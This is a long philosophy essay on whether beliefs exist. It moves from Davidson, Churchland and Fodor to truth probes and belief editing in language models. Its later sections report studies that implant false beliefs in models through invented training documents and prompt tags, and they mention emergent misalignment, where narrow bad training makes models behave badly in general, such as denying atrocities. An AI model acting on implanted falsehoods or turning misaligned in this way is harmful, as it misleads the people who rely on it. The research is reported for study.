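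On Hlobil's view, the norm of evidence applies to Martin and Clare whether or not they care about it, so both have the belief and deserve criticism. Papineau would also say that they have the belief, and that it is unjustified. But he would say they ought to give it up only because something else is at stake, such as the jobs of the firm's employees.

These philosophers agree that Martin believes Paul is innocent, though they disagree about the criticism. We can tell that he believes it from what he says, what he infers and whom he trusts with the keys. If he merely hoped that Paul was innocent, we would not criticise him for defying the evidence, but he would also have asked for the keys back. It seems more natural to say that the criticism fails to apply because the state is a hope than the reverse. For a single belief, then, the evaluative reading looks right.

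### What Davidson's argument needs

Martin easily meets Davidson's requirement, which was never about a single belief, because his belief about Paul fits with thousands of others. This describes how Martin thinks, and it can be true even if neither he nor anyone else *ought* to think coherently.

Schroeder (2003) defends the title claim of *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* by separating a norm's categories from whatever gives the norm its force. A hotel's dress code, for example, divides clothes into formal and informal. A historian could use the same division to count formally dressed guests in old photographs without holding that any of them should have dressed formally. Davidson similarly uses logic and decision theory to sort subjects into those who have attitudes and those who do not. The sorting works whether or not anyone ought to follow their principles.

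A descriptive requirement of rough coherence would give Davidson most of what he wants, since people plainly meet it and a complete neuroscience would not show otherwise. The requirement also does not weaken his case against strict laws, because that case depends on whether physics has any counterpart to rational coherence.

If the standard of coherence is merely descriptive, Davidson's defenders would lose the quick argument that neuroscientists study what *does* happen and so cannot compete with an account of what *ought* to happen. Whether someone is roughly coherent is also a question about what does happen. McDowell would lose more, because his account of explaining by reasons depends on the "ought" that a descriptive standard leaves out.

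The defence might still be normative in a weaker sense. Ralph Wedgwood, whose argument McHugh and Whiting report, thinks that belief requires some dispositions to reason well and that nobody can specify good reasoning in wholly non-normative terms. It is usually reasonable to believe the accounts, but not if the bookkeeper was bribed, used the wrong ledger or had a grudge against Paul. The exceptions seem endless, and only a clause like "unless there is good reason not to" covers them all. If Wedgwood is right, an interpreter needs the concept of a good reason to find out whether her subject is coherent, even though her finding doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. McHugh and Whiting leave open whether someone could list the exceptions in neutral terms. A complete list would remove the last reason to call the requirement normative, but people would meet it as well as before.

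## Eliminativist replies to the argument from normativity

Even if Wedgwood is right that interpreters cannot do without the concept of a good reason, an eliminativist can ask how that protects beliefs. In his 1981 paper, Churchland replied to the appeal to norms by arguing that the logical relations in folk psychology don't make it normative, that it credits people with much less than ideal rationality, and that we could restate the norms of good thinking in a better vocabulary.

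### The law of belief and the gas law

Churchland's sample law describes people as reasoning validly from p and "if p then q" to q, and it is tempting to conclude that it states a norm. Churchland compares it with the classical gas law, in which R is a constant:

| | Law of belief | Gas law |
|---|---|---|
| What we know about x | x believes that p, and that if p then q | x has pressure P, volume V and quantity μ |
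| Abstract relation the law uses | p and "if p then q" entail q | P times V, divided by μ times R, is a certain number |
| Exceptions | confusion, distraction and the like | very high pressure or density |
| What follows | x believes that q | x has temperature PV/μR |

Churchland holds that the law of belief is no more normative than the gas law, because logical relations are abstract facts, just as mathematical ones are. If two moles of gas fill a 50-litre tank at a pressure of 100,000 pascals, the temperature is 100,000 × 0.05 ÷ (2 × 8.31), or about 301 kelvins. The gas law relies on facts about multiplication and division, but nobody thinks that the gas *ought* to be at 301 kelvins. In his view, norms come in only because we happen to value most, though not all, of the patterns that folk psychology describes. According to another of his laws, roughly, anyone who wants something with all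 their heart and learns that they won't get it will be shattered, barring unusual strength of character. This law is just as much a part of folk psychology, yet nobody thinks people ought to be shattered.

The best answer is to consider the law from the point of view of someone making up her mind. A nurse believes that her patient is allergic to penicillin, and that if he is, he must not have a certain drug. She doesn't use the law to predict what she will end up believing. She works out that he must not have the drug, and her reason for believing this is that it follows from what she already believes. If she fails to draw the conclusion, she has made a mistake. A gas doesn't work out its own temperature, and if it turns out to be at 320 kelvins when a physicist predicted otherwise, the physicist has made the mistake.

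Churchland can accept this description and say that the nurse, like the rest of us, values valid inference. His comparison refutes the quick argument from logical relations to norms, but it doesn't show that norms get their authority *only* from what we value. That further claim is also awkward for an eliminativist, because valuing something looks very much like a propositional attitude. If there are no such attitudes, Churchland needs another account of valuing.

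### How much rationality folk psychology requires

Some defenders excuse the failures of folk psychology by saying it describes an ideal, which people live up to imperfectly because of noise and breakdowns in the brain. Churchland answers that its laws describe only a "very minimal and truncated rationality". Suppose an astronomer finds that a planet is not where Newton's laws say it should be. She could give up the laws, distrust the telescope or look for an unseen body pulling the planet off course. We cannot predict which she will choose, or work out which would be wisest, from a law about inferring q from p and "if p then q". Churchland thinks folk psychology's picture of reasoning is feeble compared with the reasoning found in the history of science, and even with what any child can do. He adds that ordinary people have no clear idea of perfect rationality for humans to fall short of.

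Sleeping and remembering aren't failures to meet an ideal, so human imperfection can't be the reason folk psychology explains so little about them.

It does much less harm to Davidson's argument, which required only that believers be roughly coherent. If anything, it helps him, because if the concept of belief requires less rationality, it is harder to discover that nobody has enough. McDowell can also agree that no list of folk-psychological laws captures good reasoning, since he thinks nobody can write down complete rules for it. In his view, an ordinary person who judges that the astronomer was wise to look for an unseen body relies on a sense of what counts as a good reason, and that sense goes beyond the laws on Churchland's list.

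### Norms without propositions

Churchland replies that even if our present standards of good thinking apply only to states with propositional content, they may not be the best standards. Children learn language with brains that can already do a great deal, and speaking is only one of many skills they acquire. He sees no reason to model the elements of thought on sentences, or to define intellectual virtue in terms of relations between sentences. Neuroscience might reveal kinds of mental activity that we cannot yet describe, and people could then decide which to encourage. He concludes that eliminativism "does not imply the end of our normative concerns".

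Churchland later drew on artificial neural networks to say more about what might replace the old standards. McCauley (1993) explains in *Brainwork* that Churchland came to think of a creature's knowledge as the strengths of the connections between its neurons. If two networks are being trained to tell vowels from consonants, one that goes wrong once in a hundred sounds is better than one that goes wrong once in five, and we can say so without attributing a belief to either. Two networks may also have sorted every sound so far in the same way but learn differently from new examples, because their connections differ. A standard that applied to the connections could still rank one above the other.

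These are genuine standards, but they depend on a right answer that comes from elsewhere. In the example, the people who train the network decide what counts as a vowel. For a whole organism, Churchland suggests that the main aim of cognition may be ever finer control of behaviour rather than truth, and he allows that an organism can achieve one without the other. Papineau's John is an example, since his false belief that he was healthy spared him misery.

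A juror has to decide whether the fingerprints on a safe support the charge of burglary, and learning which verdict would contribute most to controlling her behaviour doesn't help her do that. If the vocabulary that replaces folk psychology can express that one thing supports another, it seems to have kept something close to belief, and the eliminativist has reformed folk psychology instead of eliminating it. If it can't, nothing replaces the juror's question. An eliminativist could reply that nothing replaced the alchemists' questions either. But Churchland offers the failures of folk psychology as *support* for the conclusion that it may be false, so he would lose his own argument too.

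### From "irreducible" to "here to stay"

Churchland reports a tempting argument, which he associates mainly with Dennett:

1. Standards of rationality apply to beliefs and desires.
2. A theory of neural mechanisms describes what happens in the brain, and contains neither beliefs and desires nor standards for them.
3. So folk psychology does not reduce to any such theory.
4. So no such theory could replace folk psychology, which is here to stay.

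The last step does not follow, as Churchland's story about alchemy illustrates. Alchemists held that spirits gave metals their character, and that matter "ensouled" by the spirit called mercury was shiny and melted when heated. Churchland imagines a clever alchemist defending this theory against modern chemistry. The alchemist says that being ensouled by mercury is an abstract state and has nothing to do with ghostly substances. Matter is in this state if it reflects light, liquefies under heat and combines with other matter in the same state. The alchemist adds that the categories of alchemy cut across those of chemistry, so they don't reduce to them, and that chemists who study particles are working at a different level. This defence might have sounded sensible at the time, but alchemy would still have been a terrible theory. Churchland's target was functionalism, which identifies mental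 states by their causal roles, but the objection applies equally to any defence of belief that relies on irreducibility alone.

Other philosophers have treated irreducibility as a reason to reject common-sense psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Feyerabend held in 1963 that our ordinary mental notions are essentially non-physical, and concluded that if physicalism is true, there are no mental processes as common sense understands them. An eliminativist could replace Feyerabend's premise with Davidson's arguments that beliefs do not reduce to brain states, and add that whatever cannot be reduced to physical science is unreal.

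That added premise is too strong, because rooks exist even though no physical description captures what makes something a rook in chess. But irreducibility doesn't show that something exists either. The alchemist's spirits would have been just as irreducible, and there were none. A defender of belief therefore needs a further premise to explain why belief is more like the rook than the spirit.

Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, describes Davidson's premise that people cannot give up their interest in belief. Davidson accepted that biologists also use concepts that don't fit into strict laws, but he thought that this interest made belief special. Suppose two astronomers disagree about whether a smudge on a photograph is a comet. Each treats the other as having a view about the same smudge, and both accept that one of them must be wrong. Davidson thought that we can distinguish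 how things are from how they seem only because we compare our views with other people's in this way. Scientists rely on that distinction whenever they ask whether a theory is true. If Davidson is right, science requires talk of belief, so no scientific theory could displace it.

Other defenders of folk psychology have made weaker claims. Stueber contrasts Davidson with Lynne Rudder Baker, who held that the common-sense conception of reality is necessary for human flourishing. Horgan and Woodward, in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, argue that folk psychology's place in our idea of a person gives us a prima facie reason not to discard it quickly. Stronger evidence could outweigh such a reason.

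Davidson's premise would fill the gap in the argument, but it is hard to establish. Davidson has to show that nothing could play the role that belief plays in science, not even standards that nobody has thought of yet. It is not enough that scientists now have to treat one another as believers, because people have often relied on a false theory when they had no better one.

### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

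Some critics try to refute eliminativism without comparing belief with its possible replacements. McCauley attributes versions of their argument to Baker and to Hilary Putnam. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A statement is meaningful only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate it.
2. If eliminativism is true, nobody has beliefs or intentions.
3. So if eliminativism is true, the statement of it is meaningless.
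4. A meaningless statement is not true, so eliminativism is not true.

Paul Churchland rejects the first step because it belongs to a theory of meaning that takes folk psychology for granted. If that theory leads to an absurd result, he argues, we can give it up. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that living things were alive because they contained a substance called vital spirit. They could have told anyone who denied its existence that, if she was right, she must be dead and her words meaningless. This reply begs the question, because she doesn't accept that life depends on vital spirit.

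The parallel with vital spirit is a good answer to anyone who thinks of belief as a hidden cause of speech. But the woman who denied vital spirit could not sensibly have denied that she was alive, and defenders of the normative view think that having beliefs is more like being alive than like containing vital spirit. On their view, a person believes something if she sincerely asserts it, gives reasons for it and answers objections, whatever is going on in her head. If they are right, Churchland provides a counterexample to eliminativism whenever he argues for it in earnest. The claim would not be contradictory, since "nobody believes anything" was true of the earth before there was life. It would resemble "I am not speaking", which can be true but is false whenever someone says it aloud.

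If belief requires particular inner states, however, Churchland can argue for eliminativism without having any beliefs. Baker and Putnam therefore beg the question if they simply assume that assertion requires belief, as does Churchland if he simply assumes that "belief" names a hidden cause, like "vital spirit". The charge of self-refutation doesn't settle what belief requires, so that dispute has to be resolved first.

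McCauley describes a second reply, in which Churchland comes closer to accepting the critics' conclusion. If thinking isn't fundamentally a matter of handling sentences, then truth, which is a virtue of sentences, may not be the most important thing to aim at. McCauley points out that this reply adds to our norms and keeps the existing ones, including truth. It also makes eliminativism harder to state. Churchland needs the old concept of truth to call folk psychology *false*, and if he says instead that it lacks some better virtue, he has to say what that virtue is.

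### Fodor's charge against interpretivism

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor was convinced that beliefs exist, but he charged that interpretivism is eliminativism in disguise. He held that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, whose sentences get their content from causal relations to the world. On this view, an interpreter's verdict is at best evidence of what someone believes.

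In a review of a collection of Davidson's papers for the London Review of Books, Fodor asked why an interpreter should always be able to find out what people think. Nobody assumes that astronomers must be able to discover the facts about the origin of the universe, which may be too distant or too long ago, and perhaps some facts about thought are also out of reach. Fodor also objected that Davidson makes a sentence's meaning depend on what an interpreter would come to believe about it.

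Someone with this view of the mind could easily arrive at the charge. Suppose Martin believes in Paul's innocence only in the sense that a charitable observer would say he does. Then the interpretivist has kept the word "belief" but given up the inner state that Fodor used it for. Churchland would agree that observers describe people this way.

Ramberg, who has tried to combine Davidson's account of rationality with Rorty's naturalism, rejects the standard of reality behind the charge. Brandom (2006), in *Naturalism Week 12*, groups him with Rorty and Huw Price as philosophers who think the demand to find a place for thought in the natural scientist's inventory of the world rests on a confusion. They want the vocabularies of natural science and thought to exist side by side. If they are right, the interpreter's norms explain how the vocabulary of belief works and do not make claims made in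 it untrue.

This answers the accusation of disguise. The eliminativist holds that "Martin believes that Paul is innocent" is false, while the interpretivist holds that it is true. An ideal interpreter also can't say whatever she likes, since she would interpret Martin differently only if something physical about him or his surroundings were different. But the imaginary alchemist could also have claimed a separate vocabulary with its own standards. To explain why belief deserves better than alchemy, Ramberg relies on his argument that we cannot opt out of talking about beliefs and desires. So he too needs to show that nothing could replace such talk.

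### Giving up a practice that nobody has refuted

European codes of honour once required a gentleman to answer a serious insult with a challenge to a duel. Duelling died out because laws, ridicule and the waste of lives turned people against it, not because a scientific discovery refuted it. If attributing beliefs is also a normative practice, people might abandon it in a similar way, even if no discovery could show it to be mistaken.

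Rockwell (1998), in *Beyond Eliminative Materialism*, argues that Paul Churchland should expect nothing worse for folk psychology than replacement by a more useful theory. Churchland thinks that better theories will probably replace all our present ones and later be replaced themselves. If every replacement showed that the old theory was false and its objects unreal, no theory that anyone ever holds would be true. Churchland avoids this conclusion by treating learning as a gradual reduction of error, with no guarantee of a single best result. Rockwell infers that scientists drop old theories because they are less useful. He finds a hint of the same idea in Patricia Churchland's remark that nothing in logic prevents us from identifying phlogiston with oxygen, though there would be no point in doing so.

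Rockwell applies this even to astrology. Kansas has a certain number of Sagittarians, however worthless the predictions about them are. But a Sagittarian is just someone born between certain dates, so a census could count them whether or not the stars affect them. The alchemists' spirits are different, because they were supposed to explain how metals behave, and nothing like them does. Rockwell's view makes it too easy to count the objects of a discarded theory as real. It protects beliefs from elimination only if what people say and do is enough for them to have beliefs, as a date of birth is enough to make someone a Sagittarian.

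It is unclear what would count as abandoning talk of belief. Churchland imagines a new language whose strings, which he calls "übersatzen", are neither true nor false and do not entail one another. It conveys information so efficiently that within two generations everyone uses it, and "übersatzenal attitudes" replace beliefs and desires. But changing the words would not be enough to abandon the concept of belief. Suppose a man shoots his friend with a gun he thought was unloaded, and tells a future court only that his brain was in state 417. The court acquits him of murder, but would have convicted him if he had been in state 418, the state of people who know a gun is loaded. This court still distinguishes what the man thought from what was the case, so it has kept the concept of belief under another name. It would have abandoned the concept if it no longer cared how the situation had looked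 to him.

A society that gave up belief would also have to stop asking people for their reasons, pointing out that they have contradicted themselves, and excusing them because someone misinformed them. Its scientists could no longer complain that a colleague had drawn a conclusion the data didn't support. That would be a far greater loss than the end of duelling, but not obviously impossible. Giving up belief would not show that the man in the dock had never thought the gun was unloaded, just as the end of duelling did not show that nobody had ever issued a challenge.

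## Holism about belief and probes that look for single propositions

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, there are no beliefs. They left open whether it does work that way. (This is William Ramsey, not the Frank Ramsey who measured credences with gambles.) Their argument depends on the claim that people ordinarily think of each belief as a separate state with its own content and effects.

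Researchers now search language models for beliefs, often one sentence at a time. Holists, who think each belief depends on many others, may wonder whether such a search could find a belief.

### Separate beliefs and distributed networks

Ramsey and colleagues supported their claim about common sense with stories. In one, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. We understand this story, so we must think that beliefs can come and go one at a time. In another, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one did.

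They then trained a small network, Network A, to sort sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", into true and false. It had sixteen input units for a coded sentence, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. But every answer depended on many weights that also contributed to other answers, so no part of the network stored only "Dogs have fur". When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and nobody could identify the difference that encoded the extra fact.

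When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take on a distinctive set of values. Ramsey and colleagues argued that this pattern of activation isn't the belief either, because it exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas beliefs last. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and hardly ever think about it. The network's *disposition* to produce the pattern does last, but it depends on the same weights as the network's other dispositions, so we can't say that one was at work while another was idle. They conceded that such a network might contain a hidden code with a separate place for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

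A holist can reply that the common-sense idea of belief includes no claim about how beliefs are stored. Ramsey and colleagues accept that nobody could believe the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. They claim only that one belief can change while the rest stay the same, and Henry's story describes such a change in terms of what he will say and do. He looks for his keys in the bedroom, but he still knows what a refrigerator is for. All of this could be true even if every connection in his brain had changed slightly during the nap.

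Clouseau's story is harder to explain away, especially for Davidson, whose argument that reasons are causes relied on similar cases, in which someone has two reasons for an act and acts on only one. The holist has to allow that Clouseau's belief about the hotel can make a difference when his belief about the train doesn't, but this doesn't mean that each belief needs its own place in the brain. If Clouseau would have withdrawn his accusation on learning that the hotel was open, he was relying on the belief about the hotel. This test can mislead us if the belief about the train would then have led him to keep the accusation, and in that case only the details of his thinking could show which belief he relied on. So common sense does require something of what happens inside a believer, but less than separate storage. Network A does not meet even this requirement, because it goes straight from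 a sentence to a verdict and never infers one sentence from another.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe tests whether a model's activations distinguish true sentences from false ones. Researchers usually build one like this:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations in one layer at the last token, when the model has processed the whole sentence.
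3. Writing h for this list of activations, they look for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
4. They test the result on statements that they did not use in step 3.

For example, if w·h + b is 2.2, the score is 0.9. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call it a truth direction.

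The labels in step 1 record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it. To read the score as the model's degree of belief, researchers have to assume the model is right about most of these simple statements, much as Davidson's interpreter assumes that speakers are right about the rabbits in front of them.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that the distinction comes from the model and not from the probe. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. After the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58.

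Early probes were less reliable than they seemed. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes their earlier test of a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023. The probe was highly accurate on the statements its creators used, but none of those were negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using labels with a method called contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. It also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations.

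Probes work better on more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on the negative versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and succeeded on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded that the earlier failures were due to the models, not the probes, although they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probe in *Social Priors* (2026) scored far higher, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models. Even so, when the cut-off let through only 1 per cent of false statements, typically only half of the true ones passed.

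Even a perfect probe would not show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. With the right equipment, we might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does not represent the word.

### Four conditions for a belief representation

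Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should satisfy to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

The first is *accuracy*. The representation should be mostly right about things we expect the model to know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why it performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement with Davidson's principle of charity. Accuracy is not enough, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth.

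*Coherence* requires that the scores roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. However, a representation of what is true in some imaginary world could be just as coherent.

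*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for beliefs about cities, numbers, people and everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is for the researcher's convenience, and that it goes against the spirit of theories on which belief needs no internal representation.

The last condition, *use*, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the representation. Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a well-known experiment of this type on a network they had trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes read the state of each square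 from the network's activations with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. When Li's team altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The effect of such a change is harder to predict in a general-purpose model, because what it does depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein add that belief requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these in language models inconclusive.

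A holist has good reason to accept coherence and use as conditions on belief, since they concern how a state connects to other states and to conduct. Accuracy is a more doubtful condition on belief itself, because it corresponds to the weaker half of charity. Descartes's deceived thinker still has beliefs, even though nearly all of them are false.

### A probe that contradicts itself

Suppose a model helps people plan journeys. Let p be "the bridge is closed" and q be "the ferry is running". A probe gives p a score of 0.9, not-p 0.6, and "p and q" 0.95. If these are the model's degrees of belief, they break two rules of probability:

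- P(p) + P(not-p) = 1, but 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5.
- P(p and q) ≤ P(p), but 0.95 is greater than 0.9.

Since "p and q" and not-p cannot both be true, these rules require their probabilities to add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.55. We can't explain the first failure by supposing that the model has suspended judgement about the bridge, because that would account only for a total below 1.

The nearest coherent scores, by least squares, are 0.75 for p, 0.25 for not-p and 0.75 for "p and q". They differ from the original scores by 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, a root-mean-square change of about 0.25. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured a similar distance for 12 models, using statements about city locations, medicines and the definitions of words. The median distance was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the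 subject. Their scores also allowed for statements that are neither true nor false, so the comparison is rough, but the probe in the example is clearly much less coherent than theirs.

A holist should not conclude from these scores that the model has no beliefs. People, too, sometimes judge "p and q" more likely than p, and Davidson's requirement of rough coherence applies to a whole set of attitudes. But to tell whether the model believes the bridge is closed, she needs to see what else it does, because the 0.9 and the other two scores could be the same whether or not it has that belief. If it sends every driver to the ferry and corrects anyone who says the bridge is open, it believes that the bridge is closed, and the probe handles negation badly, perhaps because it is responding to the words "bridge" and "closed", which all three sentences contain. If the model sends half the drivers over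 the bridge, and its answer changes with the wording of the question, it has no settled belief for the probe to find.

Dies and colleagues also used probes to measure how well a belief holds up alongside others. A model may score "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally highly but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less secure. For each statement P that a model believed according to the probe, they took every other statement x that it did not disbelieve, and estimated the probability of P given x by probing the sentence "Given x, P". The stability of P is the fraction of these statements for which the estimate stays above the model's threshold t for belief:

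γ(P) = (number of x with Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (total number of x)

If P stays above the threshold for 70 statements out of 100, its stability is 0.7. The score for P alone typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs moved more, on average, than equally strong but more stable ones in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. A holist would expect this, because a single score doesn't measure how a belief is connected to others. The coherence of the scores is weaker evidence. The researchers trained the probe for "Given x, P" on labels from the same logic they later used to test coherence, so some of the coherence may come from the training.

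### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can also try to change a belief and see what else changes. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing, which Chalmers explains, to locate in a language model the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled its activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time and found that a middle layer was especially important for bringing the answer back. When they adjusted that layer's weights to make the model answer "Rome", the edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when later researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can normally make that connection,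 so the edit seems to have changed how the model continues certain phrases more than what it believes.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting a false belief in a language model, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The first method stated the claim in a persuasive prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, edited facts directly in the model's weights. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

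The researchers measured what they called "belief depth". A deep belief affects tasks that do not mention it, survives challenges, and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's activations. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it had spread, the researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Direct editing did badly on all the tests and often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompted models passed the tests of spread but often gave up the claim when another model argued against it. Models trained on documents usually kept the claim and argued back, but they did worse with the most absurd claims. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

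A standard truth probe did not reveal the difference between prompting and training on documents. With both methods, the probe mostly scored the false claim as true and the fact that claim had replaced as false. If the researchers had relied on the probe alone, they would have thought the two methods worked equally well.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe on a smaller model implanted with 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained the probe to separate true from false claims on all the subjects but one, and tested it on the remaining one. It detected most of the false claims, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about plausible earlier events. They warn that the model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim the probe detects. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages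 do, and the probe may have been detecting traces of that wording.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They counted how often it relied on a claim without mentioning the tag. On claims it had never seen in training, the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. However, when a user pushed back, it gave up claims more readily than models trained on one claim at a time. They also translated both models' activations into words and counted terms like "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model dealt with a false claim in the tag, but the trained model treated such claims much like true ones.

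Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag made it look even more convinced on some tests. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training a model on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. An interpretivist might say that a model that passed every possible test would have the belief, but these rewards covered only a narrow range of questions.

Probe results also did not match conduct in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The researchers trained models to speak as historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. They trained some models on 300 answers in character, and others more thoroughly on a description of the character's outlook. For comparison, they studied "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes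 a model behave badly in general. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's scale runs from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one.

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
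| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned models faced different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, thorough character training made models defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe's score less than half as much. The character-trained models may have been playing a role more persistently, or the probe may have missed a real change of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

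### Logging a system's thoughts

A probe tests a statement that somebody has already chosen. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious programme, "thought logging", which would use a system's internal workings to produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also show which attitudes led to which others. For Clouseau, it would show whether he was thinking of the hotel or the train.

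A complete log of a system's attitudes would be endless, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the most important attitudes, or only active judgements, which a network would encode in its activations. Lasting beliefs would be in the weights. This division avoids Ramsey and colleagues' objection that activations do not last long enough to be beliefs, but a log of active judgements would leave out most of what a system believes.

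No present method comes close to a full log. To use probes, researchers must already know the right answers, and probes work better for beliefs than for goals. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations using only a few active units at a time, researchers do not have to choose the statements in advance. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one with 34 million units on their model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. But this method mostly finds concepts. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Feng and colleagues took a first step towards detecting whole propositions in 2024, with probes that find names and countries and then match them, as in "Greg lives in Italy". A model's written reasoning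 already consists of sentences, but it can be an inaccurate account of what led to an answer.

Chalmers says that thought logging does not require a system to be built around beliefs and desires. Holism is no obstacle to it either. A dictionary lists words one at a time, although its compilers could work out what each word meant only by studying how people used it with other words. A log could also list beliefs one at a time, even if we could justify each entry only by how well it fitted with the rest and with the system's behaviour.

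### What holism implies about a good probe

For a holist who follows Davidson, it does not matter where a model stores a belief, as long as the model's conduct makes sense as a whole.

A successful truth probe also would not show that beliefs have separate locations. A truth direction is the same for every sentence, so finding one does not reveal a separate place for "Paris is in France". The output unit of Network A worked as a perfect truth probe for its sixteen sentences, and Ramsey and colleagues still denied that the network contained separate beliefs. They said that a hidden code would undermine their argument. The ability to edit any one fact without disturbing others would be better evidence of such a code than a truth probe. The failures of AlphaEdit and the Eiffel Tower edit are only weak evidence against it, because a better technique might succeed.

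However, holism does imply that if a probe is tracking belief, the score for not-p should fall when the score for p rises. *Social Priors* checks this with models that each accept one invented world and reject three others. Negating claims about the accepted world should lower their scores, and negating claims about the others should raise them. Holism also implies that a change in belief should spread to related questions and affect what the model does.

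The comparison by Slocum and colleagues fits this prediction. They broke each false story into single-sentence claims before applying AlphaEdit, so the edits covered the surrounding details as well as the main point. The edits still did not produce a connected belief, whereas training on documents did. But that training also taught the model many of the connections directly, so it does not show that one new belief spread by itself. Even if one had, a system with separately stored beliefs could achieve the same result by inference. The experiment supports holism about what counts as a belief, but not any particular view of how beliefs are stored.

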